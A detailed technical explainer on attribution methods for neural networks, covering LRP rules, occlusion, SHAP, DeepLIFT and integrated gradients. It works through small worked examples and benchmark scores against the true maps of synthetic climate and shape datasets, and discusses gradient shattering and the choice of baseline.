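Setting x₁ to zero changes the output from 2 to −2, so x₁ gets 4. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 4, so x₂ gets −2. Both values are correct. The method needs no slopes, so it works for any model that returns an output.

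Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call this version Occlusion-1 because it replaces one input at a time. They point out that it, too, amounts to the input times an average slope. Occlusion averages the slope as a single input changes, rather than as all the inputs change together, as in integrated gradients. Occluding blocks of pixels can give a very different map, and in their example only large blocks highlighted the main object in the photograph.

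### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a network's prediction among its inputs. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced it for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. A forward pass first records the value of every unit. LRP then assigns the output a "relevance" equal to the prediction and works backward, dividing each layer's relevance among the units of the layer below until it reaches the inputs. According to *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), relevance passes through ReLUs unchanged, and only the weighted connections redistribute it.

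LRP is a family of methods because there are many rules for the division. LRP-z, which the software paper *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes as the rule that the others more or less build on, divides a unit's relevance in proportion to what each lower unit contributed to its total:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the value of lower unit i times its weight into upper unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of these contributions plus the bias of unit j.

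In the example, LRP divides the output's relevance of 2 in proportion to the four contributions, 2, 2, −3 and 1. These sum to 2, so each unit's relevance equals its contribution. The first unit passes its 2 to x₁. The second unit has a total of 1, the sum of 2 from x₁ and −1 from the bias, so x₁ gets 2/1 times the unit's relevance of 2, which is 4, and the bias absorbs −2. The last two units pass −3 and 1 to x₂. The map is (6, −2), the same as for Input×Gradient.

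The two methods give the same result in every network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. The relevance of the second unit, 2, is its value (1) times the slope of the output with respect to it (2). To pass this relevance down, LRP-z divides it by the unit's total. When a ReLU is on, its total equals its value, so the two cancel and only the slope is left. Multiplying by the contribution of x₁, which is x₁ times its weight, gives the input times the slope along that path. When a ReLU is off, both methods pass down zero. The same cancellation happens in every layer, so the result holds at any depth. Shrikumar's and Kindermans's teams both proved this in 2016, and Kindermans's team extended the proof to max-pooling, which sends all the relevance to the unit with the largest value.

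The proofs require the denominator zⱼ to include the bias. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* limits the equivalence to networks without biases and cites Ancona's team for this, but Ancona's team states that condition for a different result, the equivalence of LRP with a method called DeepLIFT. The two maps in the example agree even though it has a bias. If a program left the bias out of the denominator, the second unit would pass only 2 to x₁ and the map would be (4, −2). That would be correct here, because the unit has a single input, but two programs can therefore produce different maps under the name LRP.

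LRP-z divides by each unit's total, so it becomes unstable when a total is close to zero. LRP-ε prevents this by adding a small constant ε to the size of each denominator. The constant also absorbs some relevance, so with the value of 0.1 that Higgs and colleagues used, the example's map would shrink to about (5.28, −1.73).

The equivalence also fails for nonlinearities other than ReLU. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP-z always equals the input times a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope of each nonlinearity f. For an active ReLU, both are 1. A sigmoid equals 0.5 at z = 0, so the ratio can become very large near zero, although the slope there is only 0.25. In their tests with sigmoid networks, the attributions were concentrated on a few inputs and made no sense.

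### LRP-α1β0 and the sign of the prediction

The αβ rule separates the positive contributions to a unit, zᵢⱼ⁺, from the negative ones, zᵢⱼ⁻:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ − β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Here zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the sums of the positive and the negative contributions. Mamalakis and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign before β, which reverses the sign of β but doesn't affect the version they used, LRP-α1β0, where α = 1 and β = 0. This version counts only the positive contributions. Its denominators don't mix positive and negative numbers that could cancel, so it avoids the instability of LRP-z.

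In the example, the positive contributions to the output are 2, 2 and 1, which sum to 5. The output's relevance of 2 therefore splits into 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and the unit with weight −3 gets nothing. The first two units each pass their 0.8 to x₁, since the negative bias no longer counts. The last unit passes its 0.4 to x₂. The map is (1.6, 0.4), so x₂ gets a positive attribution even though it lowered the output by 2.

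A rule that keeps only positive contributions can still highlight an input that lowers the output overall. This happens because the rule checks the sign of one connection at a time, and such an input can have a route to the output along which every step is positive. For x₂, that route goes through the last unit. If we merged the two copies of ReLU(x₂) into −2·ReLU(x₂), the network would compute the same function, but the route would disappear and the map would become (2, 0).

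This probably explains what Mamalakis and colleagues found on the temperature data. When they applied LRP-α1β0 to a linear model, it returned only the cells with positive contributions, and they suspected that the mixing of signs grew with the model's complexity. A linear model has one route from each input to the output, but each cell in their neural network feeds 512 units in the first layer alone, so almost any cell is likely to have some positive route.

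Every nonzero attribution in the map has the same sign as the prediction. Relevance starts as the prediction and keeps its sign as it passes down through the network, because each ratio zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ is zero or positive. Suppose x₁ falls to 0.5 while x₂ stays at 1. The output is then 0.5 − 3 + 1 = −1.5, and the true contributions are 0.5 and −2. The positive contributions are 0.5 and 1, so the prediction of −1.5 splits into −0.5 and −1, and x₁ gets a negative attribution even though it raises the output. On a real map, the whole globe would be shades of red in a month with a positive prediction and shades of blue in a month with a negative one.

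Deep Taylor Decomposition, from 2017, leads to nearly the same maps by a different route. For each unit it looks for a root point, a nearby set of inputs x̃ at which the unit's relevance would be zero, and credits each input with its distance from that point times the slope there:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (∂Rⱼ/∂xᵢ, evaluated at x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

In ReLU networks, Deep Taylor generally reduces to LRP-α1β0. The two can differ more in the first layer, because the choice of root point depends on which values the inputs can take, and temperature anomalies, unlike ReLU outputs, can be negative. Deep Taylor also works only for positive outputs, so it would return no map for the prediction of −1.5.

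Higgs and colleagues also describe a milder option, LRP-γ, which multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ and leaves the negative ones unchanged. With γ = 0 it is the same as LRP-z. A larger γ favours positive contributions more strongly.

### Composite LRP and the flat rule

Composite LRP uses LRP-z in the fully connected layers near the output and LRP-α1β0 in the convolutional layers near the input. This is meant to combine the signs from LRP-z with the smoother maps from LRP-α1β0. According to Mamalakis and colleagues, Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as best practice for deep convolutional networks.

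The example shows how this combination can keep the signs, if we treat its upper layer as fully connected and its lower layer as convolutional. LRP-z first gives the four units relevances of 2, 2, −3 and 1. LRP-α1β0 then passes each of these down with its sign intact, so x₁ gets 2 + 2 = 4 and x₂ gets −3 + 1 = −2, which are the correct values. LRP-α1β0 caused the sign error in the upper layer, but it causes none in the lower layer because the relevances it starts from are already signed. The match is exact partly because each unit in the example has only one input. In a convolutional layer, a unit takes input from a window of pixels, and all the relevance it passes to them has the same sign.

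A further variant adds the flat rule in the lowest layer or layers. This rule ignores the weights and values and divides each unit's relevance equally among the nⱼ inputs connected to it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ / nⱼ

The map becomes coarser, and the user controls how coarse by choosing how many layers get the flat rule. Unlike the other LRP rules, the flat rule can give relevance to an input of zero. It makes sense only in convolutional layers, because in a fully connected layer it would spread every first-layer unit's relevance evenly over the whole globe. If the example network were fully connected, with weights of zero on the missing links, the flat rule would produce the map (1, 1).

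Mamalakis and colleagues tested two more layer-by-layer methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Both use the training data to estimate which part of each unit's input is signal and which is distraction. PatternNet projects the signal back to the input, and PatternAttribution also multiplies by the weights to turn the signal into an attribution.

### Shapley values

SHAP methods approximate Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a network, the players are the inputs. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in a subset S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The Shapley value of input i among d inputs is

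φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when input i joins the subset. The first is the fraction of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average effect of switching input i from its baseline to its actual value, over every order in which one could switch the inputs.

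Two inputs can be switched in only two orders. Switching x₁ first takes the output from 0 to 4, and switching x₂ then lowers it to 2. Switching x₂ first takes the output from 0 to −2, and switching x₁ then raises it to 2. The effect is 4 for x₁ and −2 for x₂ in both orders, so the Shapley values are (4, −2).

The 458 ocean cells have 2⁴⁵⁸ subsets, a 138-digit number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs. Lundberg and Lee proposed two approximations in 2017, KernelSHAP and Deep SHAP.

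KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. It describes each subset by a mask z, a list with a 1 for every input that is present and a 0 for every input at its baseline. It runs the network on a sample of masks and fits the outputs with

v(z) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_d z_d

The fit weights a mask with s inputs present by

(d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of masks of that size. The two extreme masks, with no inputs and with all of them, would have infinite weight, so the fit has to match them exactly, which guarantees completeness. Masks close to either extreme count most, because they come closest to showing what one input does by itself. For 458 cells, all the masks with a single cell present have a combined weight of 1, and all those with half the cells present have a combined weight of about 0.009.

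If the regression used every possible mask, its coefficients would be exactly the Shapley values. In the example, the masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) have outputs of 4 and −2, so the fit is perfect and gives φ₁ = 4 and φ₂ = −2. On a real map, the user chooses the number of masks and needs several hundred just to determine 458 coefficients. Grouping neighbouring cells into blocks called superpixels, which the method treats as single inputs, reduces the number of coefficients. The user also chooses the baseline, which can be one map or a set of maps to average over.

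### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP looks inside the network and needs only a backward pass for each baseline. It builds on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues developed because a slope can miss the effect of a ReLU that is off for the current input but was on at the baseline. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the baseline and the input, and records how much every unit changes. It then gives each connection a multiplier, meaning the change at its upper end per unit of change at its lower end. For a weighted connection this is the weight, and for a ReLU it is

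(change in the ReLU's output) / (change in its total)

The multipliers combine like slopes in the chain rule, multiplied along each path and then summed across paths. An input's attribution is its combined multiplier times its difference from the baseline.

In the example, the second unit's total rises from −1 at the baseline to 1, while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. Its slope at the input is 1. The combined multiplier for x₁ is 1 + 2 × 1/2 = 2, and with x₁ = 2 its attribution is 4. The attribution for x₂ is −2, as before. Input×Gradient gives (6, −2) instead of (4, −2) only because it uses the slope of 1 for the second unit rather than the multiplier of 1/2.

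Deep SHAP can repeat the calculation for many baselines drawn from the training data and average the results.

### When the correct methods disagree

Integrated gradients, occlusion, KernelSHAP and Deep SHAP all produce the true map of the example. The first three would do so for any additively separable function, because the effect of each input then never depends on the others. The methods don't all agree even for a single unit with two inputs, such as G(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Again at (2, 1) with a zero baseline, the output is 2 and the maps are as follows.

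| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Deep SHAP | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Input×Gradient and LRP-z | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Occlusion counts the joint effect of the two inputs twice, once for each input, so its attributions don't sum to the output. Deep SHAP gives the same attributions as integrated gradients here, not the Shapley values it is supposed to approximate. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls Deep SHAP exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, but this unit is a counterexample. For functions like G, it is also less clear which map is the true one.

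### What the maps cost

The table gives the approximate computation needed for one map of the temperature benchmark's 458 cells. It also gives the example's map at (2, 1). A "pass" is one forward pass plus one backward pass, except where the table lists forward passes only.

| Method | Settings | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | none | 1 pass | (3, −2) |
| SmoothGrad | noise size, number of copies m | m passes | (2.66, −1.68) |
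| Input×Gradient | none | 1 pass | (6, −2) |
| Integrated gradients | baseline, number of steps | usually 20–300 passes | (4, −2) |
| Occlusion | replacement value | 459 forward passes | (4, −2) |
| LRP-z | none, or ε | 1 pass | (6, −2) |
| LRP-α1β0 | none | 1 pass | (1.6, 0.4) |
| Composite LRP | rule for each layer | 1 pass | (4, −2) |
| KernelSHAP | baselines, number of masks M | M forward passes per baseline | (4, −2) |
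| Deep SHAP | baselines | about 1 pass per baseline | (4, −2) |

All of these methods are practical for a small network, but occluding every cell in all 100,000 test maps takes about 46 million forward passes, compared with 100,000 passes for Input×Gradient. Occlusion takes longer as the number of inputs grows, and Ancona and colleagues mention that methods of this type can take hours for a single image. Mamalakis and colleagues list Deep SHAP as computationally demanding, probably because the computation grows with the number of baselines. Explaining several outputs multiplies the computation for every method that relies on backward passes.

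LRP used to require special code for each type of layer. Ancona and colleagues showed in 2017 that LRP-ε takes only a few lines of code in a framework such as TensorFlow. The user replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with f(z)/z and then runs an ordinary backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) extends this idea with DynamicLRP, which sends relevance back through the graph of individual operations that these frameworks already record for computing slopes.

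## Scoring the maps against the truth

Each synthetic dataset supplies a true map for every prediction, so a researcher can put a number on how well a method's map matches it. In both of their 2022 studies, Mamalakis and colleagues used the pattern correlation, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation calculated across the cells of two maps:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

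Here aᵢ is the method's value for cell i, tᵢ is the true contribution of that cell, and ā and t̄ are the averages over each map. The correlation is 1 when the two maps have the same pattern, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when they have opposite patterns.

### What the correlation misses

Suppose the true contributions of four cells are (3, −2, 1, −2) and a method returns (3, 2, 1, 2), with the right sizes but without the minus signs. The true map averages 0 and the method's map averages 2, so the method's deviations from its average are (1, 0, −1, 0). The numerator is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2. The squared deviations sum to 2 for the method and 18 for the truth, so the denominator is √36 = 6, and the pattern correlation is 2/6, or 0.33.

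If we also drop the signs from the truth, the two maps are identical and the correlation is 1.0. So the same map can score badly or perfectly, depending on which version of the truth we compare it with, and the two studies used different versions to score LRP-α1β0.

The correlation also doesn't depend on a map's overall level or scale. The map (13, 8, 11, 8) is the true map with 10 added to every cell. It shows all four cells raising the prediction, and its attributions sum to 40 instead of 0, but its pattern correlation is still 1.0. Doubling every value in the true map would also give 1.0. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a map satisfies completeness or correctly shows how many millimetres of rain a patch of ocean supplied. Readers can't check either one from the published maps, because the group divided each map by its largest absolute value before drawing it.

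One alternative is a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the cells. Krell and colleagues tried one for a related score, which measures how well the sizes of the attributions match the effect of changing single cells. Saliency and Input×Gradient were almost indistinguishable with ranks but differed substantially with Pearson's formula. The team also wanted attributions to be roughly proportional to the cells' contributions, which a rank correlation doesn't measure.

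Another option is to report several scores. Higgs and colleagues used a small system with known equations and separately measured whether a method got the signs, the most influential input, the ranking and the sizes right. They concluded that no single measure was a reliable summary. On the four-cell map, separate scores would show that the sizes match perfectly but half of the signs are wrong.

### The temperature maps

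Mamalakis and colleagues tested eight methods on the temperature network: saliency, SmoothGrad, Input×Gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion, LRP-z, LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor. They scored the maps for all 100,000 test samples, so the averages don't depend on which examples they chose.

Mamalakis and colleagues found that Input×Gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP-z tied for the highest average pattern correlation, at about 0.8. Saliency and SmoothGrad averaged almost zero.

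A correlation of 0.8 is good but leaves visible errors. Its square is 0.64, so the method's map accounts for 64% of the variation between cells in the true map, while the network accounts for 99% of the variation in the output. At least part of this gap probably arises because the network can divide contributions among correlated neighbours differently from the formula.

The maps from the group's linear regression scored about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.8 for the neural network with a good attribution method.

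Input×Gradient and integrated gradients tied, although only integrated gradients would have returned the true map if the group had applied both to the exact formula. In the grid cell worked through earlier, an anomaly of +2 has a true contribution of 0.63, but the slope there is −0.5, so Input×Gradient would give −1.

These errors occur only where the local function bends between zero and the cell's anomaly. Four of the five break points fall at random probability levels, so about 39% of cells have no such bend in a given month. Input×Gradient would be exact for those cells. The other 61% should have given integrated gradients an advantage, but no advantage appeared in the averages. The network's departures from the formula may have outweighed the advantage, or the network may have smoothed over many of the bends.

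Two of the four methods, Input×Gradient and LRP-z, are mathematically the same in a ReLU network, so they had to get the same score. Their agreement is not independent evidence that either is right.

### A map with the wrong Atlantic

LRP-α1β0 did worse than LRP-z, for example on one test sample with a positive prediction. In the true map for that sample, the positive contributions come mainly from the eastern tropical Pacific, the southern Pacific and the southeastern Indian Ocean. The Atlantic, mostly in the tropics, lowers the output.

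Input×Gradient and integrated gradients reproduce this pattern, with correlations of about 0.8. Occlusion and LRP-z score about 0.82. Since LRP-z and Input×Gradient are equivalent here, the 0.02 difference between them is probably rounding.

LRP-α1β0 shows the entire Atlantic as a positive contributor. Someone who saw only this map would conclude that the state of the Atlantic had raised the season's rainfall, when in fact it had reduced rainfall. Deep Taylor's map has the same error.

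This is the same sign error as in the two-input network. The rule can't colour any cell blue when the prediction is positive. It coloured the Atlantic red instead of leaving it blank, presumably because the Atlantic cells also had some positive routes to the output.

To find out whether this was typical, Mamalakis and colleagues scored LRP-α1β0 against two altered versions of the truth, one with the negative contributions set to zero and one with them replaced by their absolute values. They reversed the sign of the correlation whenever the prediction was negative, since the method's whole map is then negative too.

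In the four-cell example, the map (3, 2, 1, 2) has a correlation of 1.0 with the absolute truth and just under 0.6 with the positive part of the truth, (3, 0, 1, 0). A method that found only the positive contributors would correlate better with the positive part. Over the 100,000 samples, LRP-α1β0 was systematically closer to the absolute truth than to the positive part, so it tends to mark cells that matter, whether they raise or lower the prediction.

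Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the mixing of signs affects all the test samples. Two histograms show only that this is the general pattern, but there is no evidence that the Atlantic map was a rare accident.

Even when the comparison ignored signs, LRP-α1β0 scored below the best methods. In the Atlantic sample, both it and Deep Taylor had a correlation of about 0.58 with the absolute values of the true attributions. The rule is therefore also less accurate about magnitudes, which the researchers explain by its neglect of negative contributions inside the network.

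For a second sample with a negative prediction, the four leading methods scored between 0.8 and 0.85. LRP-α1β0 coloured every highlighted region blue, and Deep Taylor returned no map.

### Why a perfect saliency map would score zero

In the Atlantic sample, saliency's signs were nearly reversed in the main regions. It was negative over the eastern tropical and southern Pacific, where the true contributions are positive, and positive over the tropical Atlantic, where they are negative. Over the whole map, its correlation with the truth was −0.08, and SmoothGrad's was −0.10. In the second sample, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.07, respectively.

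These numbers are no larger than chance would produce. Two unrelated maps of 458 independent cells typically have a correlation of around 0.05, positive or negative. Smooth maps can easily have larger correlations because they contain fewer independent patches.

A correct saliency map can score poorly because it shows the slopes, while the true map shows each cell's contribution. Suppose the output is a linear function of the same four cells, with slopes of (3, 2, 1, 2). This month's anomalies are (1, −1, 1, −1), so the true contributions are (3, −2, 1, −2). The correct saliency map is (3, 2, 1, 2), which scored 0.33 earlier. If every anomaly has the opposite sign next month, the contributions become (−3, 2, −1, 2), but the slopes stay the same, so the correlation is −0.33. The average over the two months is zero.

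The same argument applies to any linear function of the temperature data, because every artificial ocean is as likely as its mirror image, in which warm and cold anomalies are swapped. Even a flawless map of the slopes would have an average correlation of zero with the true contributions. The benchmark's local functions are nonlinear, so the slopes aren't quite the same in the mirror-image month. But the group drew the slopes for warm and cold anomalies independently, so there is still no reason to expect a correlation.

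A backwards region also has a simple physical explanation. If a patch of ocean is colder than usual and its slope is negative, the cold raises the output. This was probably true of the eastern Pacific in the Atlantic sample. The saliency map would then correctly show that warming the patch would lower the output, and the attribution map would correctly show that its present temperature had raised it.

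A fair test of saliency would compare it with the true slopes. The published dataset contains the six slopes of each cell, so anyone can make this comparison, but the 2022 study didn't report one. Higgs and colleagues compared saliency with the system's sensitivities in their test with known equations, and the two matched well. Saliency was almost uncorrelated with attributions that weight the slope by the input.

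### Adding SHAP to the temperature test

None of the eight methods in the 2022 temperature test was a SHAP method, so the test did not measure how well SHAP works on climate fields. Krell and colleagues mistakenly describe SHAP as already validated in that test, though elsewhere in their own study they list it as an addition to the original eight.

In their own experiments, they applied KernelSHAP to networks trained on their rebuilt version of the temperature data and got results very similar to those of Input×Gradient. With a million samples, both methods came close to the true maps. This is useful because KernelSHAP works for any model and lets the user choose the baseline, whereas Input×Gradient always uses a baseline of zero.

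The result depended on giving KernelSHAP enough computation. With 1,000 or 5,000 evaluations of the network per map, the attributions changed when the team repeated the calculation. They became stable at 10,000, or more than 20 per ocean cell.

Krell and colleagues also tried LIME, another popular method that changes the inputs and fits a simple linear model to the network's responses. Its maps had practically no agreement with the truth, so they dropped it from the analysis. They mention that a variant called Faster-LIME gave results comparable to SHAP in other work, so the problem may be with the standard version rather than the general idea.

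### The circles and squares

In the journal version of the temperature study, Mamalakis (2022) added a warning that the four leading methods might do less well on other problems or with other kinds of network. The test on circular and square frames, which uses a convolutional network, supports this warning. Composite LRP ranks first there, while Input×Gradient and integrated gradients fall to the middle of the ranking.

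The evidence is thinner than for the temperature data. The numerical scores come from two example images, one of which the group explained twice, once for the class the network chose and once for the class it rejected. Here are the approximate pattern correlations that Mamalakis and colleagues report for them:

- composite LRP: 0.8–0.9
- composite LRP with the flat rule: 0.7
- Input×Gradient, LRP-z, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP: 0.5–0.6
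- PatternAttribution: 0.4
- LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor: 0.1–0.2

Mamalakis and colleagues also scored many more images, but they describe the outcome only in words. Composite LRP was consistently the best attribution method, LRP-α1β0 was the worst, and the others fell in between. So we can rely on the top and bottom of the ranking more than on the exact scores or the order in the middle.

LRP-α1β0 scored lowest, doing about as well as a copy of the input image, which can be made without using the network. In the first image, the squares cover 270 of the 4,225 pixels and the circle covers 180, so a map that gave +1 to every pixel in these shapes and 0 to the background would have a pattern correlation of 0.19 with the truth. In the second image, the circle covers 342 pixels and the squares 255, and the same kind of map would score 0.14.

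This score of 0.1–0.2 isn't comparable with the 0.58 in the Atlantic sample. The group scored LRP-α1β0 against the truth with its signs on the frames, but removed the signs before scoring it on the Atlantic sample. The lower score therefore isn't evidence that the method works much worse on images.

PatternAttribution also gave positive values to frames that counted against the prediction. It could still score 0.4 by giving those frames smaller values. For the first image, a map that gave the circle the same sign as the squares but coloured it about 60% as strongly would score about 0.4.

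A map can score well while leaving out all the evidence against the prediction. If we give +1 to the squares in the first image and 0 to everything else, including the circle, the correlation is 0.79. A scientist who saw only that number might think the map was nearly as good as composite LRP's, even though it omits one of the three frames. This is a good reason to look at the maps as well as the scores.

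Input×Gradient and integrated gradients lost points for a different reason: they mostly gave each frame the right sign, but their values varied sharply from pixel to pixel. As a rough guide, if a method gave each frame pixel its true value plus Gaussian noise, and gave the background zero, the noise would have to be about one and a half times as large as the true value to bring the correlation down to 0.55. About a quarter of the frame pixels would then have the wrong sign, so we could still tell red frames from blue ones but couldn't trust the colour of any one pixel.

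The background helped methods that multiply by the input. Most of each image consists of zeros that should get no attribution, and these methods automatically give them none. When the group shifted all the pixel values by −1, the frames became the zeros, and the same property became a serious fault because the methods gave the frames no attribution.

The group didn't score saliency on this dataset because they didn't consider it comparable with the true attributions. Its maps still mostly had the right sign on each frame. This makes sense because Input×Gradient multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, and every frame pixel has the value 1, so the two methods give the same map there. The temperature anomalies vary in size and sign, so multiplying by them makes a large difference.

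SmoothGrad gave mostly negative slopes in the first image and mostly positive ones in the second, whereas saliency mostly gave squares and circles opposite signs in both. The likely cause is that the group added too much noise to the images. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, equal to the difference between a frame and the background, so it would obscure most of the shapes the network had learned to recognise.

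### Gradient shattering

Mamalakis and colleagues attribute part of the noise in the slope-based maps to gradient shattering, the tendency of gradients in deeper networks to look like noise. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea to help explain why very deep networks are hard to train.

Researchers built untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, then calculated the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With a single hidden layer, the slope changed gradually, so nearby inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, in which the slope at one input is almost no help in predicting the slope at the next.

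This happens because a slope is a sum over all the routes from the input to the output, and a route counts only if every ReLU along it is on. If two inputs each switch on half of the units in a layer, and a quarter of the units are on for both, then half of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other. Each further layer halves the share of routes that the two inputs have in common, so after L layers the correlation between their slopes is 1/2ᴸ, or about 3% for five layers and 0.1% for ten.

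Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decline. Balduzzi and colleagues show that the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L in networks with skip connections and batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer. The slopes of a 50-layer network of this type still had some structure, but the team could not distinguish those of an ordinary network of the same depth from noise.

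Their result compares the slopes at two different inputs, whereas the speckle in a map is noise between neighbouring pixels of one input. The two kinds of noise are related in a network that recognises a shape equally well wherever it appears. In such a network, the slope at one pixel equals the slope at the next pixel after the whole image shifts by one pixel, so if small changes in the image scramble the slopes, neighbouring pixels will have scrambled slopes too. The frames network meets this condition only approximately, because its last layers are fully connected.

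Shattering would explain why composite LRP does better here. In the convolutional layers, its LRP-α1β0 rule prevents large positive and negative shares from alternating between neighboring pixels, so the map stays smooth. The flat rule then blurs the map further, which makes it somewhat less accurate at the edges of the frames and lowers the score to about 0.7.

Depth alone can't explain why the ranking changed between the two datasets, though. Input×Gradient scored 0.8 on the temperature network, which has six layers of ReLU units, and 0.5–0.6 on the frames network, which has five. The formula of Balduzzi and colleagues would predict slightly more noise in the temperature network, but it describes untrained networks, and they expect training to reduce the shattering. Mamalakis and colleagues also call shattering only a partial explanation, noting that the frames network is not very deep.

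Max-pooling may also cause speckle, because the slope passes back through only one position in each block. The fully connected temperature network has no max-pooling layers.

The true map divides attribution equally among a frame's pixels, which may also favour smooth methods. If the network relies mainly on corners and edges, an uneven map might describe the network accurately and still score lower, while composite LRP could score higher by smoothing out the unevenness. We can't determine from the pattern correlation how much of composite LRP's lead comes from this.

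The results don't support a single ranking of the methods for all networks. Composite LRP couldn't have outperformed LRP-z on the temperature data. That network has only fully connected layers, where composite LRP applies the LRP-z rule, so the two methods' maps would have been identical. On a convolutional network almost twice as deep, which the group trained to count atmospheric rivers, the slope-based maps were too noisy to read.

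The table gives the scores from both datasets. The temperature scores are averages over all 100,000 test samples unless noted otherwise, and the frame scores come from the example images.

| Method | Temperature data | Frames | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | about 0 | no score | Readers mistake sensitivity for attribution |
| SmoothGrad | about 0 | no score | As for saliency; large noise can bury the pattern |
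| Input×Gradient, LRP-z | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 | Speckle in convolutional networks |
| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 | Speckle in convolutional networks |
| Occlusion | 0.8 | not tested | Counts joint effects more than once |
| LRP-α1β0 | lower than LRP-z; 0.58 against the absolute truth in one sample | 0.1–0.2 | Gives evidence for and against the same sign |
| Deep Taylor | 0.58 against the absolute truth in one sample | 0.1–0.2 | As for LRP-α1β0; no map for negative predictions |
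| Composite LRP | not tested; same as LRP-z | 0.8–0.9 | Gives nothing to inputs of zero |
| Composite LRP with flat rule | not tested | 0.7 | Blurs fine detail |
| PatternAttribution | not tested | 0.4 | Often gives opposing evidence the wrong sign |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 | Speckle in convolutional networks |
| KernelSHAP | not in the 2022 test; close to Input×Gradient in 2025 | not tested | Unstable with too few evaluations |

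## Choosing the baseline

An attribution explains why a network predicted one value rather than another, and the baseline determines the other value. Some methods let the user choose the baseline, but Input×Gradient and LRP-z always use an input of zero, and the meaning of zero depends on how the data were prepared.

### A change of units

Suppose a network has learned a rule for melting snow, y = 0.5·(T − 273), where T is the air temperature in kelvin and y is the melt in centimetres a day. At 283 K it predicts 5 centimetres. The network stores this rule as a slope of 0.5 and a bias of −136.5, so Input×Gradient gives the temperature an attribution of 283 × 0.5 = 141.5 centimetres, about 28 times the prediction. If we measure the same temperature in degrees above 273 K, the input is 10, the bias disappears, and the attribution is 5 centimetres.

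Both numbers are correct for a baseline of zero, but zero is a different temperature in each case. In kelvin it is absolute zero, where the formula gives −136.5, so the result is 5 − (−136.5) = 141.5. The larger number is therefore the difference between snowmelt at 283 K and the formula's value at absolute zero, which is not a useful comparison.

With integrated gradients, we can choose 273 K (about 0 °C) as the baseline. The attribution is then (283 − 273) × 0.5 = 5 using kelvin and (10 − 0) × 0.5 = 5 using Celsius, because both calculations start from the same physical temperature.

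In Fahrenheit, the input is about 50 and the slope is about 0.28, so Input×Gradient gives about 14. Only the position of zero affects the result, because Fahrenheit's smaller degree makes the input larger and the slope smaller by the same factor.

### Shifting every pixel

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) devised a test for this problem in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*. They added a constant to every input of a network that classifies handwritten digits, and adjusted the biases in its first layer so that all its predictions stayed the same. They argued that a reliable method should therefore return the same map as before.

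Mamalakis and colleagues repeated the test on the circular and square frames after subtracting 1 from every pixel, so the frames went from 1 to 0 and the background from 0 to −1. This shift lowers each first-layer unit's total by the sum of its weights, and adding that sum to the unit's bias restores the total.

| Method | Map after the shift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, SmoothGrad | Kept | A constant shift doesn't change the slopes |
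| Composite LRP with flat rule | Kept | The flat rule ignores the input values |
| PatternAttribution, Deep SHAP | Kept | Both use the training data, which shifted too |
| Input×Gradient, LRP-z, LRP-α1β0, composite LRP | Zero inside the frames | They multiply by the input, which is now zero there |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Zero inside the frames | The frame pixels no longer differ from the baseline |

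Most of the maps that changed showed only the outlines of the frames. Since every frame pixel was now zero, these outlines must consist of background pixels just outside the frames. The group also trained a new network on the shifted images and got very similar maps, so the edited biases were not the cause.

### Is a score of zero wrong?

Mamalakis and colleagues called this behaviour "ignorant to zero input", because the methods attribute nothing to a zero input, whatever its effect on the prediction. Their second example was a sum of cosines with every input at zero. Each term adds cos(0) = 1 to the output, yet these methods would give every input an attribution of 0.

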